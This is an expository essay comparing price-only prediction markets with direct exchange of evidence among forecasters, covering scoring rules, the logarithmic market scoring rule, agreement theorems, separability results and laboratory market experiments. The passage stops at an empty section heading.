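# Sharing evidence versus trading on it: direct information exchange between forecasters and price-only prediction markets

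## Two ways to pool what forecasters know

In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose payoff depends on a future event. Traders who know something about the event have a reason to buy or sell, their trades move the price, and outsiders read the price as a forecast. The best-known academic example dates from 1988, when the University of Iowa let people trade on that year's US presidential election. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004) report in *Prediction Markets* that over four presidential elections, the Iowa prices in the final week missed the parties' vote shares by about 1.5 percentage points on average, compared with 2.1 points for the last Gallup poll.

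In price-only aggregation, forecasters pool knowledge by trading, and others see the price but not the reasons behind it. Economists have long asked how well prices pool knowledge. A separate line of work uses direct exchange, in which forecasters tell each other their evidence or reasons as well as their probabilities.

Suppose a ferry terminal is due to open by 1 June. An electrician on the site knows that the power supply has passed its inspection, and a clerk in the port office knows that the gangway manufacturer has postponed delivery. Each has private evidence, meaning a fact, result or argument that bears on the question and that only one or a few forecasters have. Without it, both would put the chance of opening on time at 50%. With only their own evidence, the electrician would say 70% and the clerk 30%.

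The electrician and the clerk could instead trade a contract that pays $1 if the terminal opens on time and starts at 50 cents. The electrician buys until the price reaches 70 cents. The clerk sees the rise, concludes that somebody has good news about as strong as his bad news, and sells until the price is back at 50. Outsiders can see the rise and fall in the trading history, but they don't learn about the inspection or the gangways.

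If the two of them talk in public instead, the forecast is again 50%, but listeners also learn the two facts. The port director can then hire a temporary gangway. A shipping agent who knows that the manufacturer keeps spares in stock can point out that the clerk's news matters less than he thought, which she could not have done from a price of 50 cents alone. The market, however, reached the right number without anyone writing or reading an explanation, and both traders staked money on their judgement.

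### Why a price reads as a probability

The ferry contract is what Wolfers and Zitzewitz call a winner-take-all contract, which pays $1 if a particular event happens and nothing otherwise. Someone who thinks the event is 70% likely values the contract at 70 cents. If it sells for 60 cents, she expects to gain 10 cents on average from each one, so she buys, and her buying pushes the price up. The price settles when nobody with money to spare still expects to gain by trading.

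The exchanges also present their prices as probabilities. Polymarket, one of the two largest, titles a page of its rules "Prices Are Probabilities" and equates 25 cents with a 25% chance. But the probability it displays is sometimes a price at which nobody can trade. Polymarket matches buyers and sellers through an order book, a list of the prices at which people are offering to trade. If the highest offer to buy is 34 cents and the lowest offer to sell is 40, the site displays the midpoint, 37, though a buyer would pay 40. When the gap is wider than ten cents, the site displays the price of the last trade.

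This reading of the price holds if traders care only about their average gain. But a contract that pays out in a recession is worth more to most people than its odds suggest, because it pays when money is scarce, so its price can be higher than the probability of a recession. Wolfers and Zitzewitz set this aside because the sums in prediction markets are typically small. That was reasonable in 2004, when the Iowa market limited traders to positions of $500. It is less obviously reasonable now that Kalshi, Polymarket's main rival, advertises its contracts as a hedge against events that could hurt its customers' finances.

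Prices can also move well before most people know the reason. In July 2003 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, dropped a plan for a market in geopolitical risks after a political uproar. An offshore exchange promptly listed a contract on whether Admiral John Poindexter, the official at the centre of the affair, would be out by the end of August. The contract traded at around 40 on a scale of 100, then jumped to about 80 within minutes of the first reports citing Pentagon insiders on an impending resignation, hours before the news became widely known. Someone watching only the price would have seen the probability double without learning why.

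### Scoring a forecast

Comparing markets with discussion requires a measure of accuracy, such as the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, while a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way. Some researchers add the squared errors for "yes" and "no" together, which doubles all these figures, so scores from different studies are not always on the same scale.

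The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened, and higher (closer to zero) is better. A forecast of 0.7 scores −0.36 if the event happens and −1.20 if it doesn't. The log score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. A forecaster who puts 0.99 on something that doesn't happen gets a Brier score of 0.98, close to the worst possible 1, but a log score of −4.6, and the log score falls without limit as the mistaken forecast gets closer to certainty.

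Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster maximizes her expected payment by reporting her true probability. If she believes 0.7 and reports it, she expects a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. If she reports 0.9 to sound decisive, she expects 0.25, the same score she would get by reporting 0.5.

Calibration is a weaker test, but it gets more publicity. *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes a study of about a million resolved questions on Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus. Events that the platforms put at p% happened about p% of the time, though the study also found systematic over- and underestimation in some highly consequential areas. *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* (Decker, 2026) criticizes calibration as a standard because a betting market that gave every team a 50% chance in every game would be perfectly calibrated but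 uninformative. That market would have a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better, while one that named the winner outright and missed 1% of games would score 0.01. The Brier or log score is therefore better than calibration for testing whether talk adds something that trading leaves out.

### The logarithmic market scoring rule

A trader using an order book needs someone to take the other side of the trade, so the ferry market, with two interested people, might never see a trade. The economist Robin Hanson solved this in 2003 with an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and will always trade. Most of the theory and many of the experiments use his best-known version, the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR).

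Ban (2018), in *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions*, describes the idea in terms of scores. A trader replaces the market's current probability with her own. Once the outcome is known, she receives the log score of her forecast minus the log score of the forecast she replaced. For the outcome that occurs, her payoff is

b·ln(new price) − b·ln(old price)

where b is a constant that the operator chooses.

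Suppose b is 100 and the electrician moves the price of "yes" from 0.5 to 0.7. If the terminal opens on time, she gains 100·ln(0.7) − 100·ln(0.5) = 33.6. If it does not, her payoff depends on the price of "no", which she moved from 0.5 to 0.3, so she gets 100·ln(0.3) − 100·ln(0.5) = −51.1. She believes the probability of "yes" is 0.7, so her expected payoff is 0.7 × 33.6 − 0.3 × 51.1 = 8.2. If she moved the price only to 0.6, she would expect 6.1, and if she moved it to 0.8, she would expect 5.4. Her expected payoff is highest when she sets the price to the probability she believes.

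The program can spare traders the logarithms by selling shares that pay 1 each if the terminal opens on time. To raise the price from 0.5 to 0.7, the electrician buys about 85 shares. The price climbs as she buys, and she pays 51.1 in total. She loses that amount if the terminal is late. If it opens on time, the shares pay 84.7, a profit of 33.6.

The clerk then moves the price back from 0.7 to 0.5. His payoffs are the electrician's with the signs reversed, so he loses 33.6 if the terminal opens and gains 51.1 if it does not. At his belief of 0.5, his expected gain is 8.7. Each trader in effect compensates the one before, so the operator owes only the difference between the final score and the opening one, which here is zero. With an opening price of 0.5, the operator can lose at most 100·ln(2), or 69.3, which is the subsidy that draws informed people in. A larger b raises this subsidy and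 makes the price harder to move, which is why economists call b the liquidity parameter.

The clerk profits at the electrician's expense. If he had told her about the gangways before she traded, she would not have moved the price and he would have earned nothing. The LMSR makes honest trading optimal for people who consider only their current trade, but Ban shows that it may not be optimal for those who expect to trade again.

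### What a perfect reasoner would conclude

Markets and discussions are both meant to reach the pooled probability, the probability a perfect reasoner would give if it had all of everyone's evidence. In the ferry case this is 0.5, and reaching it requires two assumptions found in nearly all the theory.

Forecasters have a common prior if they would all agree when none of them had private evidence. The electrician and the clerk have one, since both started at even odds. The information structure describes what each person could learn, as opposed to what they have learned. It includes the fact that electricians hear about inspections and clerks about deliveries, and how often each kind of news turns up when terminals open on time and when they do not. Suppose the electrician would have heard of a pass by now in 70% of the cases where the terminal opens on time and 30% of those where it does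 not, and the clerk would have heard bad news in 30% and 70% of those cases, respectively. If the two pieces of news are independent given whether the terminal opens on time, combining them multiplies the even starting odds by 7/3 and then by 3/7, which brings them back to even.

The clerk could do this sum from the price alone because he knew the information structure, which real traders rarely do. He could tell how strong the news behind a rise to 70 cents must be, and he could assume that this news was not his own.

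Suppose two forecasters both say 70%. If they have separate facts of equal strength, the odds are 7/3 × 7/3, and the pooled probability is 84%. If they both read the same announcement, it is 70%. The forecasts are identical in both cases, so their average is 70% either way. Evidence that several forecasters share is called overlapping evidence, and simply adding up their forecasts counts it more than once. Drawing on earlier work, *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) cites this overlap as a reason to collect explanations, because reports of belief alone do not show which evidence is shared and which is new. Prices can still reach the pooled probability under some conditions, which depend mostly on how the facts combine.

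### Four degrees of exchange

Forecasting systems differ in how much they let people see of each other's knowledge, and it helps to separate four degrees.

With price only, participants and onlookers see the current price and past trades.

At the next degree, people see each other's forecasts, as analysts on Wall Street do. Ban describes how analysts publish estimates of a company's earnings from years to days before the announcement, finance websites compute a consensus, and the analysts watch and no doubt influence each other. In the ferry case, an onlooker would see one forecast of 70% and one of 30%. The onlooker would learn that two people disagree, which a price of 50 cents doesn't show, but still wouldn't learn about the gangways.

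In free discussion, members of a team tell each other what they know and argue about it. The facts reach the whole team, though not necessarily anyone else. Deciding how to pay the members is awkward. Ban considers giving every participant the score of the group's final forecast, so that everyone benefits from an accurate forecast and has a reason to reveal what they know. But this gives them no reason to reveal it quickly, and people with no information can free-ride, joining to benefit from others' evidence without contributing any.

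Hossain and colleagues propose a market with paid disclosure, where a trader can earn something for submitting a forecast, a piece of evidence, or both. They object that existing markets show what the crowd believes but not why. But somebody has to judge whether a piece of evidence is any good, whereas forecasts can be scored against what happens. Ban also worries that experts often do not know which part of their belief comes from information that only they hold.

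### What the large exchanges pay for

In 2026 the large exchanges pay people to trade but not to explain their forecasts. ReadWrite's *Prediction Market Volume Hits $19.46B* (2026) reports $19.46 billion in trading for a single week in late September, 80.5% of it on Kalshi. *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (Radde 2026) reports $2.7 billion in trading on the US midterm elections. Beyond trading profits, the platforms reward activity that makes trading easier. Under Kalshi's *Liquidity Incentive Program*, members earn a share of up to $1,000 per market per day for leaving orders in the book. Kalshi scores those orders every second on their size and how close they are to the going price. Until September 2026 it also paid cashback in proportion to trading volume. Polymarket makes daily payments for orders near the midpoint, and since November it has given traders in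 its upper tiers rebates of 10% to 60% on their fees.

Kalshi and Polymarket both have places to talk. According to Kalshi, members of Kalshi Social can attach a post of up to 800 characters to a position, and others can like it or reply. Kalshi describes the feed as a space to exchange ideas and does not vouch for what members write there. Polymarket has comment threads, which developers can filter to show only comments from people with money in the market. There is no offer of payment for a post on any of these pages. The programmes in Kalshi's help index cover liquidity, referrals and bug reports. The closest thing to a bounty on information is the $25 to $1,000 or more that Kalshi pays for private reports of errors or ambiguities in a market's rules. A clerk who learned about the gangways could make money on either exchange by trading on the fact, but posting it would make him money only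 through contracts he already held.

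## When trading alone can pool the evidence: majority and parity questions

If a port clerk trades on the gangway delay without posting about it, the forecast is just as good as long as other traders can infer his news from the price. The electrician and the clerk reached the pooled probability this way. Economists have spent fifty years working out when this is possible in general.

### Agreeing without showing the evidence

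A fact is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have a common prior and their probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities are equal.

To prove this, suppose it is common knowledge that Ann says 70% and Ben says 40%, and consider all the situations that this common knowledge leaves open. Ann says 70% in every one of them, whatever she has privately seen, because otherwise her 70% would not be common knowledge. So the event has a probability of 70% across all these situations taken together. The same argument applied to Ben gives 40%. An event can't have two probabilities across the same situations, so Ann and Ben must say the same number.

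Aumann's theorem doesn't show how people reach common knowledge of each other's probabilities, or whether the probability they agree on is any good. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) addresses both questions. In its model, two people take turns stating their probabilities, and each statement lets the listener rule out every situation in which the speaker would have stated a different one. If there are finitely many situations, this process must end, after which both probabilities are common knowledge and therefore equal.

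When people exchange only their probabilities, the number they reach is called the indirect communication equilibrium. If they showed each other their evidence instead, they would reach the direct communication equilibrium, which is the pooled probability.

The path to agreement can look strange. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Rational Dialogues*, construct a case where two rational people, speaking in turn, give probabilities of 25%, 25%, 25%, 25%, 75% and 75%. Each repeated 25% gives the listener new information, because it rules out situations in which the speaker would have been certain and said 0 or 100%. Someone reading only the transcript would think that the two had agreed from the start and then both changed their minds for no reason. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis also prove that any finite series of probabilities, however erratic, could come from two rational people,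 provided that nobody disputes a claim of certainty.

In the 1982 paper they showed that the two equilibria can differ, so that people agree on a number that isn't the pooled probability. They also showed that with a finite number of situations and a prior picked at random, the two coincide with probability 1. Different pieces of evidence then nearly always lead to different probabilities, so a listener who hears the probability can tell which evidence lies behind it.

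### Two coins

Suppose someone tosses two fair coins, and each of two traders sees a different one. A contract pays $1 if both coins are heads, so it opens at 0.25. If the first trader sees tails, she knows the contract is worthless and sells until the price is 0. If she sees heads, the contract is worth 0.5 to her, and she buys until the price gets there. The second trader can now infer her coin from the price. He combines that with his own coin and trades until the price is 1 if both are heads and 0 otherwise. The final price equals the contract's true value, even though the traders never told each other what they saw.

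If the contract instead pays $1 when the coins match, it opens at 0.5. Whether the first trader sees heads or tails, the other coin matches hers with probability 0.5, so she has no reason to trade. The second trader learns nothing from her inaction and has no reason to trade either. The price never moves from 0.5, although the two traders together know the answer. If either told the other what their coin showed, the other would know whether the coins match.

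The failure goes away if the coins are biased. Suppose both traders know that each coin lands heads 60% of the time. The chance of a match is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, so the contract opens at that price. The first trader moves the price to 0.6 if she sees heads and to 0.4 if she sees tails. The second trader infers the first trader's coin from the price, compares it with his own, and moves the price to 1 or 0. The matching contract therefore fails only when both coins are exactly fair, which is why Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis call such cases rare.

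Nearly balanced coins are more of a problem in practice than in theory. If the coins land heads 50.1% of the time, the first trader should move the price to 0.501 or 0.499, but an exchange that quotes whole cents would show 50 either way. She would also have little to gain by trading. In an LMSR market with b = 100, a trader who has seen heads expects to make only about 0.0002 by moving the price from 0.500002 to 0.501. If the coins landed heads 60% of the time, she would expect to make about 1.3 by moving it from 0.52 to 0.60.

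### Majority questions and parity questions

In a market, a trader sees only a price that mixes everybody's views, whereas two people stating probabilities in turn see each other's. Richard McKelvey and Talbot Page closed most of this gap in 1986. They showed that if people have a common prior and a suitable summary of their probabilities, such as the average, is common knowledge, then all the individual probabilities must be equal. Lars Nielsen and colleagues later extended the result from the probability of an event to the expected value of any quantity, such as a contract's payoff.

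Neither result guarantees that the common number is the right one. In *Computation in a Distributed Information Market*, Feigenbaum, Fortnow and colleagues (2005) worked out which contracts do. In their model, each trader knows one yes-or-no fact, and together the facts determine whether the contract pays. In every round, each trader bids what she honestly thinks the contract is worth, the price is the average bid, and everyone updates on the price.

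Three traders each see the result of their own fair coin flip, and a contract pays 1 if at least two of the coins are heads. A trader who sees heads needs at least one more head from the other two, so she bids 0.75. A trader who sees tails needs both, so he bids 0.25. The average bid is 0.25 if there are no heads, 0.42 if there is one, 0.58 if there are two and 0.75 if there are three. Because each average corresponds to a different number of heads, everyone can count the heads after one round, and the price goes to 0 or 1 in the next.

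If the contract instead pays when the number of heads is odd, every trader bids 0.5 whatever she has seen, so the price never moves. Computer scientists call this a parity question, and the matching coins are the smallest example. Adding traders doesn't help, because with a hundred coins, ninety-nine of the traders could tell each other everything and still put the probability at 50%.

Feigenbaum and colleagues proved that the price always reaches the truth, whatever the common prior, if the contract's rule is a weighted threshold function. Write each fact as x = 1 for yes and x = 0 for no. The rule is a weighted threshold function if there are fixed weights w such that the contract pays exactly when

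w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ 1

For the majority of three coins, each weight is ½. The weights are also ½ for "both heads" and are 1 for "at least one head".

To see why, suppose trading stopped with every trader putting the probability that the contract pays at 0.6. Each trader would then agree with an outsider who had seen only the prices, even though she also knows her own fact. So, given what is public, each fact must be equally common whether or not the contract pays, and the weighted sum must have the same average in both cases. But the sum is at least 1 whenever the contract pays and below 1 whenever it doesn't, so the averages differ. Trading therefore can't stop at 0.6, and the same argument rules out every other price except 0 and 1.

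They also proved the converse: for any rule that is not a weighted threshold function, some prior leaves the price stuck. Parity is not the only such rule. Suppose that a cargo will arrive if the northern port and northern railway are both open, or if the southern port and southern railway are both open, and that four traders each know whether one of these links is open. An open link can only help, as in a majority vote and unlike in parity, but no weights fit this rule. If the threshold is 1, the two weights on each complete route must total at least 1, so all four total at least 2. But the northern port and southern railway must total less than 1, as must the southern port and northern railway, so the same four weights total less than 2. Now suppose the prior gives a probability of one quarter to each of these four pairs being the only open links. Every trader then puts the chance of arrival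 at 50%, whether her own link is open or shut, and the price stays there.

When the price reaches the truth, it takes at most as many rounds as there are facts. Each round, the price gives everyone one more equation that the unknown facts must satisfy. Some contracts need at least half that many rounds. Feigenbaum and colleagues list the model's simplifying assumptions: everyone bids honestly, each trader's effect on the price is known, and the price has unlimited precision.

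### Traders who think ahead

Honest bidding is a strong assumption when money is at stake, because a trader who expects to trade again may gain by waiting or bluffing. Ostrovsky (2012) dropped this assumption in *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*. He modeled a few large, strategic traders who trade for an unlimited number of rounds, in one version through a market scoring rule such as the LMSR. He found that whether trading pools their information depends on whether the contract is separable.

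In words, a contract is separable if the traders can never all agree on a value for it unless that value is correct. This depends on the information structure as well as on the contract, and it has to hold for every common prior. To put it in symbols, let ω stand for a possible state of the world, X(ω) for what the contract is worth in that state, and Πᵢ(ω) for the set of states that trader i can't tell apart from ω. The contract is non-separable if there are a prior P and a number v such that

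(i) P(ω) > 0 for at least one state ω where X(ω) ≠ v, and

(ii) E[X | Πᵢ(ω)] = v for every trader i and every state ω with P(ω) > 0, with the expectation taken under P.

Otherwise it is separable. Condition (ii) means everyone values the contract at v, whatever they have seen, and condition (i) means v may be wrong.

The matching contract meets both conditions when P gives each of the four results a probability of 1/4 and v is 0.5. The both-heads contract can't meet them together. If a result with a tail is possible under P, the trader who sees the tail values the contract at 0, so v must be 0. Everyone else must then value it at 0 too, so two heads is impossible and 0 is correct. If no result with a tail is possible, both coins are certainly heads and everyone correctly values the contract at 1.

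Ostrovsky proved that the price of a separable contract converges to its correct value in every equilibrium, meaning every set of strategies from which no trader would gain by deviating alone. For a non-separable contract, there is a prior and an equilibrium in which the price doesn't converge to that value. To prove convergence for separable contracts, he considers an outsider who sees only the trades and whose beliefs must eventually settle. If they settled while she was still unsure of the contract's value, separability implies that some trader would disagree with the price. That trader could profit by correcting it in any late round, so the trader's strategy could not have been optimal. Bluffing may delay convergence but can't prevent it. Ostrovsky showed that equilibria exist in some versions of his model, but he did not show this for the scoring-rule version in which late profits count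 as much as early ones.

His examples of separable contracts include any contract that pays in exactly one state, any contract on the highest, lowest or median of the traders' signals, and any contract whose value rises steadily with the sum of those signals. The last group includes the weighted threshold functions. It also includes the ferry terminal contract if the pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome, because each piece then adds a fixed amount to the logarithm of the odds, and the pooled probability rises with the total. Trading has the most trouble when the meaning of one fact depends on another, as when heads is good news only if the other coin is also heads.

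The theorem also assumes that traders are willing to bet on their best estimate. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) found, in theory and in an experiment, that markets in separable contracts can fail to pool the evidence when some traders have only vague probabilities and dislike betting on them.

### How much depends on exact balance

The matching contract is non-separable under Ostrovsky's definition even with 60% coins, because a separable contract must meet the definition's condition under every prior, and this one fails under at least one. Honest traders with 60% coins still reach the truth. Ostrovsky left partly open whether strategic traders would too. If none of them randomizes, they do for almost any prior, because each trade then only rules out states, and the remaining states are almost never perfectly balanced. A trader who sometimes bluffs at random also shifts the odds among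 the remaining states, which could in principle balance them.

People who set up markets rarely know what information the traders will have. Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024), in *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition*, asked which contracts are separable for every information structure and found only two kinds. The first pays one amount in a single state and another amount in all the rest. The second pays its highest amount in one state, its lowest in another, and something in between in all the rest.

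They then let traders buy extra information. This can break a tie, because a trader with even a rough tip about the other coin no longer values the matching contract at exactly 0.5, and trade can begin. As information gets cheaper, almost all contracts come to pool the evidence for every information structure. The exceptions are contracts that pay the same amount in two states and either more in two others or less in two others. Galanis and Mikhalishchev call this a small class, which is true among all possible payoffs, but it includes most of the contracts that people trade. Prediction markets mostly trade contracts that pay $1 or nothing, and a candidate can usually win in more than one way and lose in more than one way. For each contract in the class, some prior and some distribution of knowledge will keep the price from pooling the evidence even when information costs almost nothing,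 though nobody has measured how often real traders are in such a position.

Another remedy is to add contracts. Chen, Ruberry and Vaughan (2012), in *Designing Informative Securities*, retell the coin problem as an election. An analyst in Washington knows whether the candidate needs to win or to lose the Iowa caucus to become president, and a caucus-goer knows whether the candidate will win it. With only a contract on the presidency, the price stays at 50 cents. If the market also offers a contract on the caucus, the caucus-goer trades on that one. The analyst learns from its price what the caucus-goer could have told him directly, and he then knows which way to trade on the presidency.

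But whoever designed it had to know that Iowa was the missing piece. Chen and colleagues proved that if the organizer doesn't know who knows what, guaranteeing the right probability for even one event can take almost half as many contracts as there are states of the world. In a US presidential election, they count more than 2⁵⁰ ways for the US states to vote. A full set of contracts is practical for a small puzzle. Research Outreach's *Information aggregation in Arrow-Debreu markets* (2020) describes a laboratory market with one contract for each possible answer, where prices came to reflect the truth once the traders had some experience.

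### Three explanations and an unknown overlap

All of these results assume that the traders know the information structure. In the coin examples, each trader knows that the other has seen a different coin. A LessWrong review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* gives an example where the traders don't know this. A coin is equally likely to be biased towards heads or tails, and it lands on its favoured side 90% of the time. Someone tosses it twice. Abigail and Benjamin each see one of the two tosses at random, and neither knows which one the other saw. Both see heads, and both say 90%. The pooled probability that the coin favours heads is 90% if they saw the same toss and about 99% if they saw different ones. By exchanging probabilities they can only get to 94%, which allows for both possibilities. If each said which toss they saw, they would know which of the two figures was right.

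This is still an exact tie because the two tosses are equally informative. If the coin were slightly more reliable on the first toss, a very precise forecast would show which toss it was based on. Osipov and Osipov (2026), in *Collective Intelligence in Science*, describe a setting where no such change in reliability helps.

In their example, a hypothesis H competes with two other explanations, A and B. Exactly one of the three is true, and each starts at one third. One expert has privately ruled out A and another has privately ruled out B, so their pooled evidence makes H certain. Separately, each of them puts H at 50%, while the uninformed experts put it at 33%. All the experts understand that private evidence can only rule out some or all of the alternatives to H. Once the forecasts are public, everyone can work out that two experts have each ruled out alternatives with a prior probability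 of one third, but not whether they ruled out the same ones.

Let u be the prior probability of everything the two experts have ruled out between them. The updated probability of H is then (1/3) / (1 − u). If everyone believes the two findings are completely different, u is 2/3 and the consensus is 1. If everyone believes both findings come from a single source, u is 1/3 and the consensus is 0.5. If everyone thinks all values of u between 1/3 and 2/3 are equally likely, the average is ln 2, or about 0.69. The evidence is the same in all three cases, but the experts' beliefs about how it overlaps differ.

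These numbers don't contradict the earlier theorems. If everyone knew that the first expert had checked A and the second had checked B, this would be equivalent to the both-heads contract, with "A is false" and "B is false" as the two heads. The price would go from 1/3 to 1/2 when the first expert traded and to 1 when the second did. Trading would also pool the findings if everyone knew only that A and B were the only things anyone could have ruled out, provided that they weren't equally likely. If A started at 40% and the other two at 30% each, an expert who had ruled out A would forecast 50% and one who had ruled out B would forecast 43%, so the forecasts would reveal what each had ruled out.

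Osipov and Osipov remove both of these aids. Nobody knows what the others were checking, and infinitely many possible findings would lead to the same forecast. The 1982 result that direct and indirect communication almost always agree was for a finite set of situations and information structures that everybody knows, and Osipov and Osipov say their setting can't be reduced to that. The consensus of 0.5 also requires the experts to share a false belief about where their evidence came from. The 0.69 is more worrying for price-only aggregation because these experts have made no mistake. Being unsure how far their evidence overlaps is enough to leave them far from certain about something that their evidence proves.

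Strictly speaking, the finite theorems apply to real experiments, which have only finitely many possible results. But the experts would have to know every result that any of the others might have found, along with its probability, and read each other's forecasts to many decimal places. That is roughly possible for a ferry terminal, where there are few things to know and it is fairly clear who would know them. It is much less plausible for strangers working on an open scientific question, the case Osipov and Osipov have in mind. A market doesn't avoid this difficulty because, as they point out, a price can't contain more information than the beliefs that went into it.

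In their example, the two experts would only have to say which explanation each had ruled out, and everyone would then assign H a probability of 1, whatever they had believed about the overlap.

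## Laboratory markets with private, public and later-published evidence

The theorems assume traders who never miscalculate, whereas laboratory markets use students. Unlike researchers studying real markets, experimenters hand out all the evidence themselves, so they can calculate the pooled probability and compare the price with it. They can also change who sees the evidence while keeping everything else the same, as Almenberg, Kittlitz and Pfeiffer (2009) did in *An Experiment on Prediction Markets in Science*.

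### Six hypotheses and seven test results

The traders had to work out the order of three genes, A, B and C, in a chain where the first gene activates the second and the second activates the third. There were six hypotheses (ABC, ACB and so on), and each had its own contract, which paid out if the hypothesis was correct.

The evidence came from tests of whether one particular gene activates another. The tests missed a real link 30% of the time and reported a false one 12% of the time, and the traders knew these rates. If all six hypotheses start out equally likely, a positive result for "A activates B" raises ABC and CAB from 17% to 37% each and lowers the other four to 6% each.

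Each market had six or seven traders, mostly students from the Boston area, and an LMSR market maker that subsidized their trading. There were seven rounds of about three minutes, with one new test result per round. In the public markets, everyone saw the result at the start of the round. In the private markets, only one trader, picked at random each round, ever saw the result. Some traders saw several results, and in a group of seven about a third would be expected to see none. In the publish-later markets, one randomly chosen trader saw the result first and could trade on it. Halfway through the round, the experimenters paused trading to show everyone the result.

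Almenberg and colleagues drew up six sequences of results and ran each sequence once in each setting, which made 18 markets. They relabelled the genes every time, and nobody took part in more than one market.

### Mispricing

To measure how far the prices were from the correct probabilities, Almenberg and colleagues used the Kullback-Leibler distance. If pᵢ is the pooled probability of hypothesis i and qᵢ is its price as a fraction of the payout, mispricing is

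Σ pᵢ · ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses. It is zero when every price is right. For a yes-or-no question with a pooled probability of 90%, mispricing is 0.01 if the price is 85 cents and 1.76 if it is 10 cents.

Mispricing multiplied by the LMSR's constant b is the profit that someone who knew the pooled probability would expect to make by correcting the price. In the ferry example, b was 100 and the mispricing was 0.082, so the electrician expected to gain 8.2 by moving the price from 0.5 to the right probability of 0.7.

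Unlike the Brier score, mispricing doesn't depend on which hypothesis turns out to be true. A market price that equals the pooled probability has zero mispricing even if the tests happen to favour the wrong hypothesis. Researchers can't use the measure outside the laboratory, for example on an election, because they don't know the pooled probability.

### Half of the private markets failed

After the last round, mispricing was higher in the private markets than in the public ones (p ≈ 0.01) and the publish-later ones (p ≈ 0.01). The public and publish-later markets did about equally well (p ≈ 0.89).

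Three of the six private markets performed about as well as the public ones. In the other three, prices were 50 to 80 percentage points away from the pooled probability, for example 10% for the correct hypothesis when its pooled probability was 90%. Almenberg and colleagues compared the private markets' prices with the average belief participants would hold if they calculated perfectly from their own private results and never traded. This average beat the price in all three failed markets. It is an easy benchmark because it includes people who have seen no results and still assign 17% to every hypothesis.

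These failures don't come from the kind of tie that stops trading on a parity question, because a positive result for "A activates B" favours the same two hypotheses whatever the other tests showed. A trade based on that result should therefore carry information. But the traders averaged more than 35 trades each, far more than they needed to act on seven test results, and they traded heavily even when nobody had private evidence. Someone who saw the price of ABC rise couldn't easily tell whether another trader had a test result or a hunch.

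Traders also made errors when the evidence was public. In one sequence, the pooled probability of ABC was 69% after five results, 89% after the sixth and 86% after the seventh. Traders who saw this sequence in public were too confident in ABC from the third round to the fifth, and their prices moved closer to the correct ones only when the sixth result also favoured ABC.

### Profiting from evidence before it comes out

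If everyone sees the evidence at once, nobody can profit from having it first, so nobody has a reason to pay for a test. Almenberg and colleagues also asked whether traders who received test results made money from them. In both the private markets (p ≈ 0.04) and the publish-later markets (p < 0.01), traders earned more the more their results raised the probability of the correct hypothesis. How informative a result looked when the trader received it, before anyone knew the correct hypothesis, did not significantly predict profit.

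Publication can even help the informed trader. Suppose she learns that ABC is likelier than its price implies and buys until the price is right. In a private market, she has to hold her contracts until the end, because selling them would push the price back down. Once everyone has seen the result, other traders should keep the price near its new level, so she can sell most of them at a profit straight away.

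Each comparison has only six pairs of markets, so the p-value of 0.89 doesn't show that public and publish-later markets are equally accurate, and the failure rate of three in six could easily be quite different in a larger study. Their similar accuracy is also unsurprising, since traders in both had seen all seven results by the end. The experiment found that trading on a result before its publication was still profitable and did no visible harm to the final price.

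The other limit is that the experimenters published the results. Every result came out in full a minute or two after the first trader saw it, and that trader could not delay or misrepresent it. A researcher with a real finding can do both, and may prefer to keep trading before anyone else knows. Testing whether people publish willingly after they have traded requires a design that lets the traders choose.

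### Majority and parity contracts with real traders

Chen and Kwasnica, in *Security Design and Information Aggregation in Markets*, tested the majority and parity questions in laboratory markets with five traders. Each trader got a private clue, G or B, with equal probability. In majority markets the contract paid 150 experimental dollars if at least three clues were G, and in parity markets if the number of G clues was odd. Otherwise it paid 50. As in the model of Feigenbaum and colleagues, the price in each round was the average of the traders' bids. Trading lasted up to ten rounds, after which the traders learned what the contract paid and started again with new clues.

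Under that model, the majority price reaches 150 or 50 in the second round, while the parity price stays at 100. Chen and Kwasnica ran five sessions with the majority contract and six with the parity contract, each with eight trading periods. Majority prices were closer to the truth (p = 0.03). In the final round, 17 of the 40 majority prices were within 25 of the contract's true value, compared with 5 of the 48 parity prices.

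The gap is much smaller than the theory predicts, though. The average error over all rounds was about 41 in the majority sessions and 52 in the parity sessions, while a price that never moved from 100 would have an error of 50. In the final round, 14 of the 40 majority prices were on the wrong side of 100, about as many as the 13 in the first round. Trading moved many of the prices on the right side closer to the truth but did not reduce the number on the wrong side. Half of the parity prices (24 of 48) ended on the wrong side, as expected by chance.

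In a majority market, an honest trader should open by bidding 118.75 with a G clue and 81.25 with a B clue. Only 13 of 200 opening bids were within about four of these values, and fewer than half were on the correct side of 100. Traders mostly bid too low, perhaps out of caution or as a tactic, since a low bid in this market helps a buyer pay less and a seller sell more.

In theory, even one such error can lead the other traders to the wrong answer. Each additional G clue should raise the opening price by 7.5. If one trader with a G clue bids 81.25, the average is 7.5 lower and the others count one G too few. With three G clues among five traders, they then get the wrong answer. The traders nonetheless trusted the price. All 55 tended to move their next bid towards the last price, including those in parity markets, where the price should give them no information.

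McKelvey and Page proved in 1986 that a public summary of everyone's probabilities can bring people to agreement, and *Public and private information* (1990) reports their experimental test of the idea. Participants acted on private evidence, saw a public statistic that summarized everyone's actions, and then acted again. Perfect reasoners would continue until they had pooled all their evidence. The participants moved in roughly the predicted direction, but their inferences were clearly less efficient, and they pooled only part of what they knew. Anyone who uses the paper's figures should also read Robin Hanson's *Correction to McKelvey and Page* (1996).

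### Coins in a jar

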